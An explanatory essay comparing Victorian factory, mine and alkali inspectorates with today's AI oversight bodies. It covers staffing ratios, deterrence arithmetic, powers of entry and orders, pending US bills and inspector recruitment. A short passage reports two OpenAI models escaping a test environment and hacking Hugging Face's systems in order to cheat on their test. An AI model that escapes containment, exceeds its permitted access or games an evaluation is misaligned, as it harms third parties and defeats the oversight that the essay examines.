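# How a small technical inspectorate can oversee a large, fast-growing industry

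## How few inspectors there have been, then and now

An inspectorate is a public body whose staff check whether firms meet safety or conduct rules. Governments run inspectorates for factories, mines and many other trades, and since 2023 a few have set up bodies to examine advanced artificial intelligence. Inspectorates' powers and methods vary a good deal, but they are nearly always small relative to the industries they oversee. The usual measure of this is the staff ratio, the number of inspectors relative to the number of sites, workers or firms. A related measure is coverage, the share of sites that inspectors visit in a year.

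Government inspectorates have been thinly staffed from the start. Britain created a series of them in the mid-nineteenth century, and several began with very few staff. Even so, Bartrip (1982) notes in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* that the historian W. L. Burn thought their influence so pervasive that the period could be called "the age of the inspector".

### Mills, mines and boilers

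Parliament had passed factory laws before 1833 without giving anyone the job of enforcing them. The 1833 Act, which covered textile mills, created four inspectors who answered to the Home Secretary. It barred children under nine from the mills, limited those aged nine to thirteen to 48 hours a week and those under eighteen to 12 hours a day, and made the youngest workers attend school. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, a study of the most forceful of the four inspectors, counts eight sub-inspectors working under them in the first year. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* puts the number of mills at 4,000, while lower estimates run to about 3,000. The twelve men therefore had between 250 and 330 mills each. The four inspectors kept most of the important decisions to themselves, and counting only them, each had 750 to 1,000 mills. UK Parliament concludes that the inspectorate was far too small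 and that mill owners widely evaded the Act.

The inspectorate was small largely for political reasons. Most textile masters in 1833 were hostile to the Act or ambivalent about it, according to Martin, and opponents predicted that it would ruin the economy. A large and expensive staff would have been hard to get through Parliament for an experiment. Ministers also seem to have expected the inspectors to enforce the law in person, travelling from mill to mill, with assistants in a minor role.

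Martin gives 15 sub-inspectors in 1845, 20 in 1864, 35 in 1868 and 55 in 1878, nearly seven times the original eight. But in the 1860s Parliament extended the law from textiles to the rest of manufacturing. An Act of 1867, which Bartrip cites, counted almost any place, indoors or out, as a workshop if a child, young person or woman did handicraft work there for an employer. The 55 sub-inspectors may well have been spread more thinly across these workplaces than the first eight had been across the mills. Martin comments that there were never enough sub-inspectors.

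Coal mining followed a similar path but started with fewer inspectors. Parliament barred women, girls and young boys from underground work in 1842, and the next year the government appointed one man, Hugh Seymour Tremenheere, to report on how the law was working and on the state of the mining districts. He was more an investigator of social conditions than a mining engineer. Repeated explosions then made underground safety a pressing issue, and in 1850 the government appointed four inspectors for the country's coal mines. By 1856 there were twelve inspection districts. Cost and the owners' resistance kept the number of inspectors down, as did the argument, still made when governments consider inspection, that if officials examine every pit thoroughly, the owner may come to treat safety as their responsibility rather than his own.

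Britain accepted that argument completely for steam boilers on land. Boilers burst often and killed many people, yet the state set up no inspectorate to examine them in factories and mills, and left the work to private associations and insurers.

### The same ratios today

Modern workplace inspectorates have far more staff than the early ones but inspect hardly any larger a share of workplaces. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the state agencies that share its work together inspect under 1% of American workplaces a year. At 1%, visits to an average workplace would be a century apart. The actual intervals vary, since inspectors return to dangerous trades and may never visit a quiet office, but most employers will not meet an inspector in any given decade.

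The public bodies that examine AI are younger and much smaller than OSHA. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best funded of the three main ones. An undated page on its website lists more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams, and £66 million a year in funding. The institute describes itself as a research organisation. Its staff test leading AI models before and after public release, study how well the models' safeguards hold up, and advise ministers.

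Its American counterpart was also founded in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary refocused it on national security and foreign competition and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents on its budget use the older name.

Those documents give two correct figures for the budget, $10 million and $15 million. The Washington think tank IFP explains the difference. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million. The loan was temporary, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can count on. It is also the newer figure. ABC News' *Staff at the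 US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that the centre has no permanent leader.

IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, but the true number is probably lower because the centre also has to buy computing power and outside expertise. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, tells job applicants only that its teams are small.

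The centre may get more money. IFP reports that the president's 2027 budget request contains $27 million for it, and NIST's slides on the same budget show a rise from $11 million to $28 million. Either sum would roughly cover what IFP calls a "limited" version of the centre, able to run basic tests on new models for the gravest risks. IFP estimates that a version able to do everything the administration has assigned to the centre would cost $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, has a similar figure in mind, close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP is campaigning for the money and so has an interest in a high figure, but it checked its estimate against staffing at UK AISI and with people who run AI evaluations.

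The third body is the EU AI Office, a two-year-old part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie today's chatbots. Counts of its enforcement staff differ by a factor of two. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the lower figure of 36 on 28 July. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a Commission official's breakdown of 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives 71 for the same two units together. The counts differ mostly because some cover one unit and others cover both. Both units seem relevant, because a case against a developer needs people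 who can read the law and people who can test the model, so about 70 is the fairer number.

Not all of those 70 are engineers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the two units, the total would reach about 110. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the work.

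### What doubling does to coverage

The arithmetic of coverage is short. Multiply the number of inspectors by the visits each can make in a year, and divide by the number of sites:

coverage = (inspectors × visits per inspector) ÷ sites

Suppose that twelve officials each make 100 visits a year, an invented figure but not an unreasonable one for people travelling by coach. If they never visit the same mill twice, their 1,200 visits cover 30% of 4,000 mills. If the industry then doubles to 8,000 mills while the staff stays at twelve, coverage halves to 15%, even though the officials make as many visits as before.

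Modest hiring does not stop coverage from falling when an industry grows quickly. If the industry doubles in two years and the inspectorate grows by 10% a year, the staff is 21% larger at the end, but coverage has fallen by about two-fifths. An inspectorate can maintain its coverage only if it grows as fast as the industry or if each inspector makes more visits, and inspectors miss things when they hurry.

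### What the inspector's shadow is worth

Low coverage would matter little if firms complied anyway, and many do. Leonard Horner, the inspector whom Martin portrays, always held that the largest and most enlightened manufacturers needed no persuading. The harder case is the owner who complies only when it pays. The standard economic account of deterrence is about that owner, and it comes down to one inequality. The firm complies when

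detection probability × penalty > what the breach saves

Detection probability is the chance that the inspectorate finds the breach in a given period. It equals the chance that an inspector comes multiplied by the chance that the visit reveals the breach. All the quantities have to refer to the same period, so a saving per year should be used with a chance of detection per year.

If inspectors visit one site in 50 each year, and a visit reveals a given breach half the time, the chance of detecting that breach in a year is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If the breach saves a firm £10,000 a year, the penalty must be more than £1 million (£10,000 ÷ 0.01), a hundred times the saving, for the expected penalty to outweigh what the firm gains.

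The table applies the same calculation to the mill example, assuming 1,200 visits a year and a 50% chance that a visit reveals the breach. The inspection coverage in the last row is roughly that of American workplaces.

| Sites | Coverage | Average wait between visits | Detection probability per year | Penalty needed to outweigh a £10,000 saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30% | 3.3 years | 15% | £67,000 |
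| 8,000 | 15% | 6.7 years | 7.5% | £133,000 |
| 16,000 | 7.5% | 13.3 years | 3.75% | £267,000 |
| 120,000 | 1% | 100 years | 0.5% | £2 million |

If staff numbers stay fixed, the penalty has to double each time the industry doubles, or the calculating owner has less reason to obey. A legislature that raises fines instead of hiring inspectors soon reaches a limit, because a mill worth £50,000 cannot pay £267,000, and raising a fine beyond what the owner has adds no deterrence. Courts are also reluctant to impose ruinous penalties for ordinary breaches. Horner's inspectors had trouble getting even small ones, because some magistrates were manufacturers themselves and acquitted on technicalities or set derisory fines. The inequality therefore needs a further factor, the probability that a detected breach leads to a penalty, which was well below one in 1840s Lancashire.

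The second chance, that a visit reveals the breach, deserves as much attention as the first. For years some mill owners ran children in overlapping shifts, which Martin calls the "false relay" system. An inspector could see the children at work but had no reliable way to tell how long any of them had been there, so visiting more often would have achieved little. When a breach is concealed, more thorough visits are better, even if inspectors make fewer of them. If an inspector spends twice as long at each site and so reaches half as many, detection improves only if the longer visit is more than twice as likely to reveal the breach. That is impossible if the shorter visit already has a 50% chance of revealing it, but may be easy if the chance is 5%.

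The inequality leaves out a good deal, including that owners rarely know their true chance of a visit and may fear damage to their reputation more than the fine. It models the least cooperative firm and is useful for working out how large a penalty must be when inspectors are few.

### What counts as a site in AI

Measured by officials per company, AI looks like the best-staffed industry in this history. Soares names eight companies in connection with the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Six signed it (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The list is incomplete, but there are certainly few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability. Seventy-two officials for eight companies is nine per company, compared with one official for some 300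 mills in 1833.

Comparing inspectorates by number of firms makes the AI Office's task look smaller than it is, because a frontier developer gives inspectors more to oversee than a cotton mill did. A mill was one building doing one thing, and an inspector who had seen it in March had a fair idea of what it would be like in September. A frontier developer has several models on sale and others in training, and its customers use them in ways it did not plan. According to Politis, the office also oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

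An inspectorate that examines only finished products can miss important events that happen during a developer's own testing. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. They did so to cheat on the test they were taking, as Stan reports.

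Suppose eight developers each release six significant models or updates a year, and each release needs a separate examination in the four areas of risk that Politis lists (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and fundamental rights). That makes 192 examinations. If each takes four people a month, the year's work is 768 person-months. The AI Office's 38 safety staff can supply 456 if they take no holidays and have no other duties, which covers 59% of the work. If developers doubled their pace of release, coverage would drop to 30%. The release rate and the four-person month are guesses, and other guesses would change these percentages a lot. But doubling the number of releases would still halve coverage, as happened with the mills, even if no new firm entered the industry.

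IFP points out that a suite of tests can be used for many years before it needs a major update, so much of the labour comes at the start. Mill inspectors could not reduce their later work in this way. But running the tests well is slow. What a model can do depends on the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to try many arrangements to find its upper limit, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check that a success or failure was genuine. IFP concludes that the government must assess models continuously, including foreign models and those that developers publish for anyone to run.

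Budgets change more slowly than the technology. The administration wrote its $27 million request for CAISI, meant to pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. IFP regards these two models as a marked jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help, and both came out before Congress could vote on the money.

The deterrence inequality also differs for AI, mainly in the penalty. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If skipping a safety measure saves that company €30 million, a detection probability of just over 10% is enough to make compliance the more profitable choice, provided the company believes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. That is a far easier target than the mill inspectors faced. UK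 AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone, so their penalty term is zero. They examine models because developers agree to let them.

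## Which powers and rules to secure first

The four factory inspectors of 1833 could make regulations that bound every mill owner, and they could act as magistrates and impose penalties on the spot. Martin calls these powers unprecedented. Parliament took both away in 1844, in an Act that also set out at length how an inspector could enter a mill, read its papers and question its workers. A new inspectorate seldom gets every power it asks for, so it helps to know what a small staff loses without each one.

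An inspector's powers are little use against problems outside the inspector's remit. Tremenheere, the lone mines inspector of the 1840s, had no responsibility for safety. He never went underground, so he also lacked the first-hand knowledge to do much about the explosions that kept killing miners.

### Entry, records and questions

The 1833 Act, as abridged on The Peel Web, let inspectors enter any mill by day or night while it was working. The UK's *Factories Act 1844* also let them enter, by day, any place they had reason to believe was a factory, and take a surgeon or constable with them. Anyone who knowingly delayed an inspector was guilty of obstruction, which was useful because a child could be taken out of the building within minutes. The Factories Act 1937 still gave inspectors much the same right of entry.

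Inspectors who cannot enter at will must visit by appointment. Notice makes a visit less likely to reveal a breach, and almost certain to miss one that the firm can tidy away overnight. This hurts a small staff most, because its influence over the hundreds of mills it is not visiting depends on their owners thinking that an inspector might arrive today. Inspectors also need to know where the sites are. The 1844 Act required anyone who opened a factory to write to the inspectors' office within a month, giving its name, location, type of work and source of power, so the handful of inspectors did not have to search for new mills.

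Inspectors need the right to examine records, because records cover the days when no inspector is present. If an inspector visits a mill every 3.3 years and the mill works 300 days a year, he sees about one working day in a thousand. The 1844 Act let inspectors examine every register, certificate and notice that the law required a mill to keep. Owners could falsify these documents, but without access to them inspectors would have known little about what happened between visits.

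The right to question staff is most valuable for breaches that leave no trace on paper, and an inspectorate that cannot speak to workers alone hears mostly the management's account. An inspector could choose to question workers alone or with others present, and could require them to sign a declaration that their answers were true. He could also question anyone who had worked at the mill in the previous two months, including people the owner had just dismissed. Privacy mattered because witnesses depended on the accused for their living, and Martin describes blatant intimidation by employers.

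### Orders, stoppages and regulations

The coal mine inspectors of 1850 could enter any pit, but they could only point out and report the dangers they found. An owner who did not want to pay for better ventilation could ignore the inspectors.

Without the power to order repairs, a small inspectorate mainly loses time. An inspector who can order a repair by a certain date may settle the matter in one visit. If he can only advise, he has to return to see whether the owner took the advice, and perhaps return again. If each dangerous pit takes three visits instead of one, an inspector who can make 100 visits a year can deal with only 33 pits instead of 100.

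The mines inspectors' reports still had some effect. Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) traces the path from the 1850 Act, through colliers' agitation for more inspection, parliamentary committees and the inspectors' reports, to a new Act in 1855 that laid down general safety rules for collieries. This is a reason to first secure the powers to enter sites, examine records and question people. An inspectorate with these powers can give ministers and the public evidence for stronger ones later. A power to issue orders is of little use to officials who cannot find out what is wrong.

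The power to stop work lets an inspector act on dangers too urgent to wait for a court. Without it, an inspector who finds explosive gas in the morning cannot keep the afternoon shift out of the pit. A stop order also shifts the burden of delay onto the firm. In an ordinary dispute, the firm keeps earning while the lawyers argue, and a small public body may run out of time or money first. Under a stop order, the firm loses money every day until it satisfies the inspector. A mistaken order is therefore expensive, and a body with few experts will make some, so it makes sense to limit the power to serious and immediate danger and allow a quick appeal.

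Rule-making power lets an inspectorate respond to a new method of evasion without waiting for a legislature. The first factory inspectors used it to experiment. Martin explains that they soon codified their early enforcement methods as regulations, which then became part of the 1844 Act, and that they sometimes asked for their own powers to be reduced. Losing the rule-making power therefore did less harm than it might have, because the regulations that worked were already in the statute, but after 1844 only Parliament could close any further gaps in the law. The objection to such a power is that it lets unelected officials write the law, and this objection was stronger in 1833, when the four inspectors could also judge the cases.

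Horner seems to have missed the magistrate's power more. In 1850 he demanded that the Home Secretary condemn a bench of magistrates that had refused to convict an owner for leaving high transverse shafts unfenced, but he failed. For a new body, the power to judge is probably the easiest to give up, provided that someone outside the industry decides the cases.

### Rules that are cheap to check

These powers are of limited use if the rule itself is hard to check. The 1833 Act limited how long children and young people could work but let mills run for much longer. Young people could work at any time between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m., a span of 15 hours. Parliament had hoped owners would employ two sets of children for half a day each, but *Factory Acts* recounts that some ran false relays instead, splitting each child's hours into separate spells.

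Howell, an inspector quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, complained in 1849 that owners were "shuffling the hands about in endless variety", so that a full set of workers was never together in one room. An inspector would have had to follow a child from early morning until evening to be certain of that child's hours. It was easy to see how long the mill itself ran. *Factory Acts* quotes an inspector who said that "the lights in the window will discover" the mill's hours but not the child's.

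Lower limits on hours made evasion easier. A 12-hour limit within a 15-hour span left three hours of slack. The ten-hour limit that Parliament set for women and young people in 1847 left five, and the relays came back at once. R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector who wrote a history of the factory system, considered it a "fatal defect" that the law did not specify when the ten hours had to be worked, according to Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*.

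The remedy was to fix the times of day when women and the young could work, instead of counting each child's hours. An Act of 1850 required women and young people to do all their work between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. Parliament left children out, so owners could keep them on to help the men after the women had gone home. An Act of 1853 extended the rule to children, completing what Martin calls the "normal day", from 6 to 6 or from 7 to 7. From then on, a child at work at 7.15 in the evening was evidence of a breach, whatever the register showed. An inspector could detect it by checking the time, as could a parent or a rival mill owner who wanted to report it.

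Parliament accepted the normal day because inspectors could enforce it, although it was a cruder and slightly weaker limit. It allowed ten and a half hours of work (twelve hours less an hour and a half for meals), half an hour more than the Act of 1847. It also banned some harmless arrangements, such as having a second set of children work from noon to eight.

The Alkali Act of 1863 applied the same thinking to pollution. Alkali makers heated salt with sulphuric acid, which gave off hydrochloric acid gas that killed trees and crops downwind. The Act required each works to condense at least 95% of the gas. Robert Angus Smith, the chemist who became chief inspector, had four sub-inspectors for the whole country. The inspectors could measure the acid escaping up a flue and compare it with the amount the works produced, so nobody had to decide whether an owner had taken reasonable care or whose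 chimney had killed a particular field of wheat.

However, a percentage limit allows emissions to grow with output. A works that produced 100 tons of gas could release five, and one that produced 200 could release ten. In 1874 Parliament added a limit on the concentration of acid in the chimney gas, which an inspector could check with a single measurement. The 1863 Act also did not cover the industry's other noxious fumes. Rules that are easy to measure tend to be narrow in this way, so a small inspectorate that relies on them has to keep checking what they omit.

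### How Horner got the law repaired

The normal working day came twenty years after the first inspectors were appointed. Horner and his colleagues supplied information to the Acts' champions in Parliament, but Martin thinks Horner did more than those champions to close the gaps in the law. Many of the gaps were deliberate concessions to interested parties, who had pressed for them while a bill was going through. The inspectors had to work with the finished Act, so they were best placed to show what those concessions had done.

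Horner sent draft bills to the Home Secretary whether or not anyone had asked for them. He wrote letters and met deputations of owners, workers and politicians. He also documented controversial matters in his official reports, despite an early Home Office rule against it, and the Home Office often made him revise the reports. In 1856 he refused to remove a statement that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the intention of the law on dangerous machinery.

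Horner's method depended on a report that the public could read and a minister who would listen. He had both, partly because of his personal standing. Home Secretaries, some of whom he knew socially, regularly consulted him before his colleagues. Even so, in 1850 the government's Law Officers refused his proposal to give workers extracts from the Act in plain language, with the important clauses in larger type. An inspectorate without someone of Horner's standing would do better with a legal right to publish its findings and a duty to report each year on which rules it cannot enforce.

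### What the AI bodies can demand

UK AISI and CAISI work by consent and have none of the six powers over developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for outside testing of models before their public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

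The EU AI Office has had legal powers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets them out as a sequence:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code.
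3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines support all three. Compared with the 1844 factory inspectors, the office is strong on records and orders, and its power over the market is close to a power to stop work. But none of the three articles, as Christoph describes them, gives officials a right to walk in unannounced or to question employees alone. The nearest substitute is a confidential online tool through which people working with developers can report violations, but it depends on someone choosing to come forward. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this tool along with other reporting channels.

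The powers also have a timing gap, because developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The obligations apply to models that a company has placed on the market, whereas the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during internal testing.

Some rules in the EU's AI Act are much easier for officials to check than others. Anyone with a browser can see whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine, or whether a developer has published a summary of its training data. But officials need expert judgement to decide whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of a model, and a small office can easily spend a year on one such case.

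### The bills in Congress

American proposals became much tougher during 2026. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In July, after the OpenAI incident, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). By early December there were three major bills on frontier AI, none of them law, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

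| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release | Schiff (Democrat) |
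| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Trahan (Democrat) |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving an inspectorate entry at will. Its evaluators would work inside companies, so they would not need to arrange visits, and they would test models before internal use as well as before sale. That would cover the stage at which the July incident happened. But officials who spend every day with a developer's staff may come to see things as the developer does.

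The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or limit the "inputs" to their development. Limits on inputs look much easier to enforce, because evaluators disagree about how to measure ability, while computing power leaves physical evidence, such as chips and electricity bills. Developers might try to disguise how much computing power they use by splitting work between data centres, so a rule on inputs would need the same care over loopholes as the rules on factory hours did.

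Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The Alkali Act also set a definite figure, 95%, but an inspector could check it by measuring acid in a flue. Officials who want to stop a model before it does harm would have to forecast the deaths, and the developer's lawyers would dispute the forecast.

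The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want it to be, in Representative Jacobs' words, "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three bills would override stronger state rules. But the states' experience suggests that the strictest proposals will struggle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills gained little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The summer's incidents may have changed that, but the SAFE AI Act still has only one Republican sponsor.

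### Access by agreement or by law

One argument for voluntary access is that it can begin sooner than access under a statute. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect two years later. CAISI meanwhile carried out its 40 evaluations without any statute. It can also change the terms of an agreement when the technology changes, and NIST says its staff wrote the agreements to be flexible for that reason.

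Voluntary cooperation also encourages candour. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. A company compelled by law might supply only what the law listed and send every answer through its lawyers. Testing also goes faster when the developer's engineers help, and they are more likely to help people whose technical competence they trust.

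However, a developer that grants access can also limit or withdraw it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The figure of 40 evaluations covers only what developers agreed to, so it does not show what they refused. A company has less reason to sign an agreement if it has more to hide. Agreements can also change with politics. NIST says CAISI's earlier partnerships were renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. An inspectorate that needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model also has a reason to judge the previous one leniently.

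The American system is less voluntary in practice than it sounds. An executive order in June asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Hashim and colleagues now describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Developers may find such a request hard to refuse, but it gives them no clear standard to meet and no obvious right of appeal.

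Compulsory testing would not help much unless CAISI had more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test. It counts roughly five frontier developers. At the release rate and testing time assumed earlier for the EU AI Office, five developers would need 480 person-months of testing a year. CAISI's $10 million would buy at most 336, or 70%, so CAISI would have to delay the remaining releases or let them through untested. The paper adds that, with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new market of private assessors.

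An inspectorate can keep most of the benefits of cooperation while holding legal powers in reserve. Horner tried persuasion first and usually went to court only when it failed or when an owner had broken a promise. The EU AI Office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and Wilson Sonsini expects it to use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. For AI, the first powers to put into law are therefore access to unreleased models and to the records of internal testing, because developers can most easily withhold these and outsiders have no other way to see them. CAISI will have to wait for both. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect until July 2028.

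## How to recruit and keep technical inspectors

Officials gain little from access to an unreleased model if they do not know how to test it, and the people who do know can earn far more elsewhere. Victorian governments had a milder version of this problem. Their mill inspectors were generalists with education and social standing who learned the work on the job, while their coal mine inspectors were mining engineers.

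### Gentlemen for the mills, engineers for the mines

The first factory inspectors got their posts through patronage. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) quotes a Yorkshire campaigner for shorter hours who dismissed three of the four as a "briefless lawyer", a "broken down merchant" and a "poor aristocrat". The fourth, Horner, had spent 25 years in the linen trade, lost money as an insurance underwriter, been elected to the Royal Society at 28 as a geologist, and resigned as head of the new University of London after quarrelling with its professors. Martin finds no evidence that he had taken any particular interest in factory conditions before 1833.

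These men turned out to suit the job. An inspector mostly had to find out how old children were and how long they had been working, which didn't require engineering training. Surgeons certified children's ages, and Horner, who had scientific training, looked for more objective tests, such as height and the state of the teeth. Social standing helped more than technical knowledge when an inspector had to confront a rich manufacturer or persuade a Home Secretary to change the law.

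The risk of an explosion in a coal mine depended on gas and air currents, and an educated gentleman could easily miss the danger. Herbert Mackworth, who took over the South Western mines district in 1851, had gained his experience in an area with a notoriously gassy seam, and he kept up with Belgian advances in ventilation. An inspector like Mackworth could tell a manager what was wrong and how other pits had dealt with it. Tremenheere could never do that. But mining engineers made their careers among the owners they now had to inspect, and probably few of them had Horner's access to ministers.

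Experience in the trade was not always an advantage. In an 1856 report quoted by Cawood, the Civil Service Commissioners judged that people "already familiar with the factory system" had made the worst sub-inspectors. Perhaps these inspectors sympathised with the owners, or had come to see practices the law now forbade as normal. The government later took a different view and appointed a considerable number of "practical working men" to the factory inspectorate between 1881 and 1890.

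Whether an outsider can recognise a breach probably matters most. Anyone with a watch could catch a mill owner making children work after hours, but only a specialist could judge a mine's ventilation. Judging whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon is much more like judging the ventilation.

### What £400 a year bought

The government paid a mines inspector £400 a year and a factory inspector £1,000. Factory inspectors at first had to cover their own travel, but one would have had to spend more than £600 a year on it to be worse off than a mines inspector, who travelled free. Horner also had a private income, whereas a working engineer had to live on his salary and could sell his skills to the industry instead.

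Low pay soon caused problems. One of the first four mines inspectors soon left for a better-paid post at a colliery, and the South Western district had its second inspector within a year. Others kept consulting, which took time from a job that was already too big and gave them a financial interest in the industry. In 1860 the Home Office itself wrote that the salary would not attract first-rate men.

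Even so, 150 people applied when the government held an examination for mines inspectors in 1855. There were twelve districts by the next year, so even if all of them had been vacant, there would have been more than twelve candidates for each. This does not contradict the Home Office. A salary of £400 could look attractive to a young engineer and still mean a pay cut for the manager of a large colliery. Low pay affected who applied more than how many, and an examination can only select from those who apply. An inspectorate that wants to know whether it pays enough will learn more from the candidates who turn it down, and from where its leavers go, than from the number of applicants.

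Examination subjects also affect who can get in. By the mid-1850s the factory inspectors had set stricter entry tests for junior posts than almost any other department. But they successfully resisted a test of legal knowledge, arguing that it might limit the choice to men trained as lawyers.

Low pay had a worse effect on junior staff, because it tempted them to take money. Of the five superintendents working under Horner in 1836, one was slow to hand over fines he had collected and another appeared to be keeping them. A third man, Daniel Webster, had twice changed districts under suspicion before he joined Horner in 1839. He lasted less than a year before an inquiry found that he had taken money from mill owners. His replacement, a political appointee, did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed.

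Horner and his colleagues dealt with this partly by imposing discipline and improving the job. In 1837 Horner told his superintendents in writing never to accept a share of a fine. From 1844 they could claim travel costs and 12 shillings for each night away from home. Later the inspectors won pensions for themselves and their staff, and a higher pay band for good sub-inspectors. They also created a career ladder. Alexander Redgrave, for example, joined as chief clerk on £150 in 1844, became a sub-inspector in 1847 and was a full inspector by 1852. Cawood argues that these reforms removed temptations the government had put in the way of powerful but poorly paid officials.

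Later governments still economised on junior staff. In 1864, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP complained that a sub-inspector needed thirty years' service to reach £500 a year and that only two in twenty could ever do so. In 1893 another MP asked why new inspectors' assistants received £100 when their predecessors had earned £200 to £300 for similar work, and warned that the low pay might tempt them to take bribes. Hansard records H. H. Asquith, then Home Secretary, replying that the Treasury had fixed the scale on the Home Office's own recommendation.

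### Hiring people whom workers would talk to

By the 1890s the factory inspectorate lacked knowledge about women's working conditions that it could not get by raising salaries. About a million and a half women worked in industry, but officials told a royal commission in 1891–92 that women brought them practically no complaints. The Trades Union Congress had been calling for women inspectors since 1878. In 1893 Asquith appointed the first two, May Abraham and Mary Paterson.

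The Home Office's first women inspectors were Abraham, who had investigated women's working conditions for the royal commission, and Paterson, who knew Scottish labour questions. The next few recruits were sanitary inspectors or clerks from the commission who had studied foreign factory laws. The Home Office did not look for engineers or mill managers. Anderson, who was chief woman inspector for 24 years, writes in *Women in the Factory* that the recruits' average age at the start was 27.

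Workers talked to the women inspectors. "Girls, it is a lady this time," one called out, and told the others to tell her everything. The women inspectors concentrated on matters that seldom reached their male colleagues, such as fines, deductions from wages, overtime, sanitation and work after childbirth. At first they chose to leave the fencing of machinery to the men, but in 1901 they began to take it up in laundries and clothing factories, where they standardised methods.

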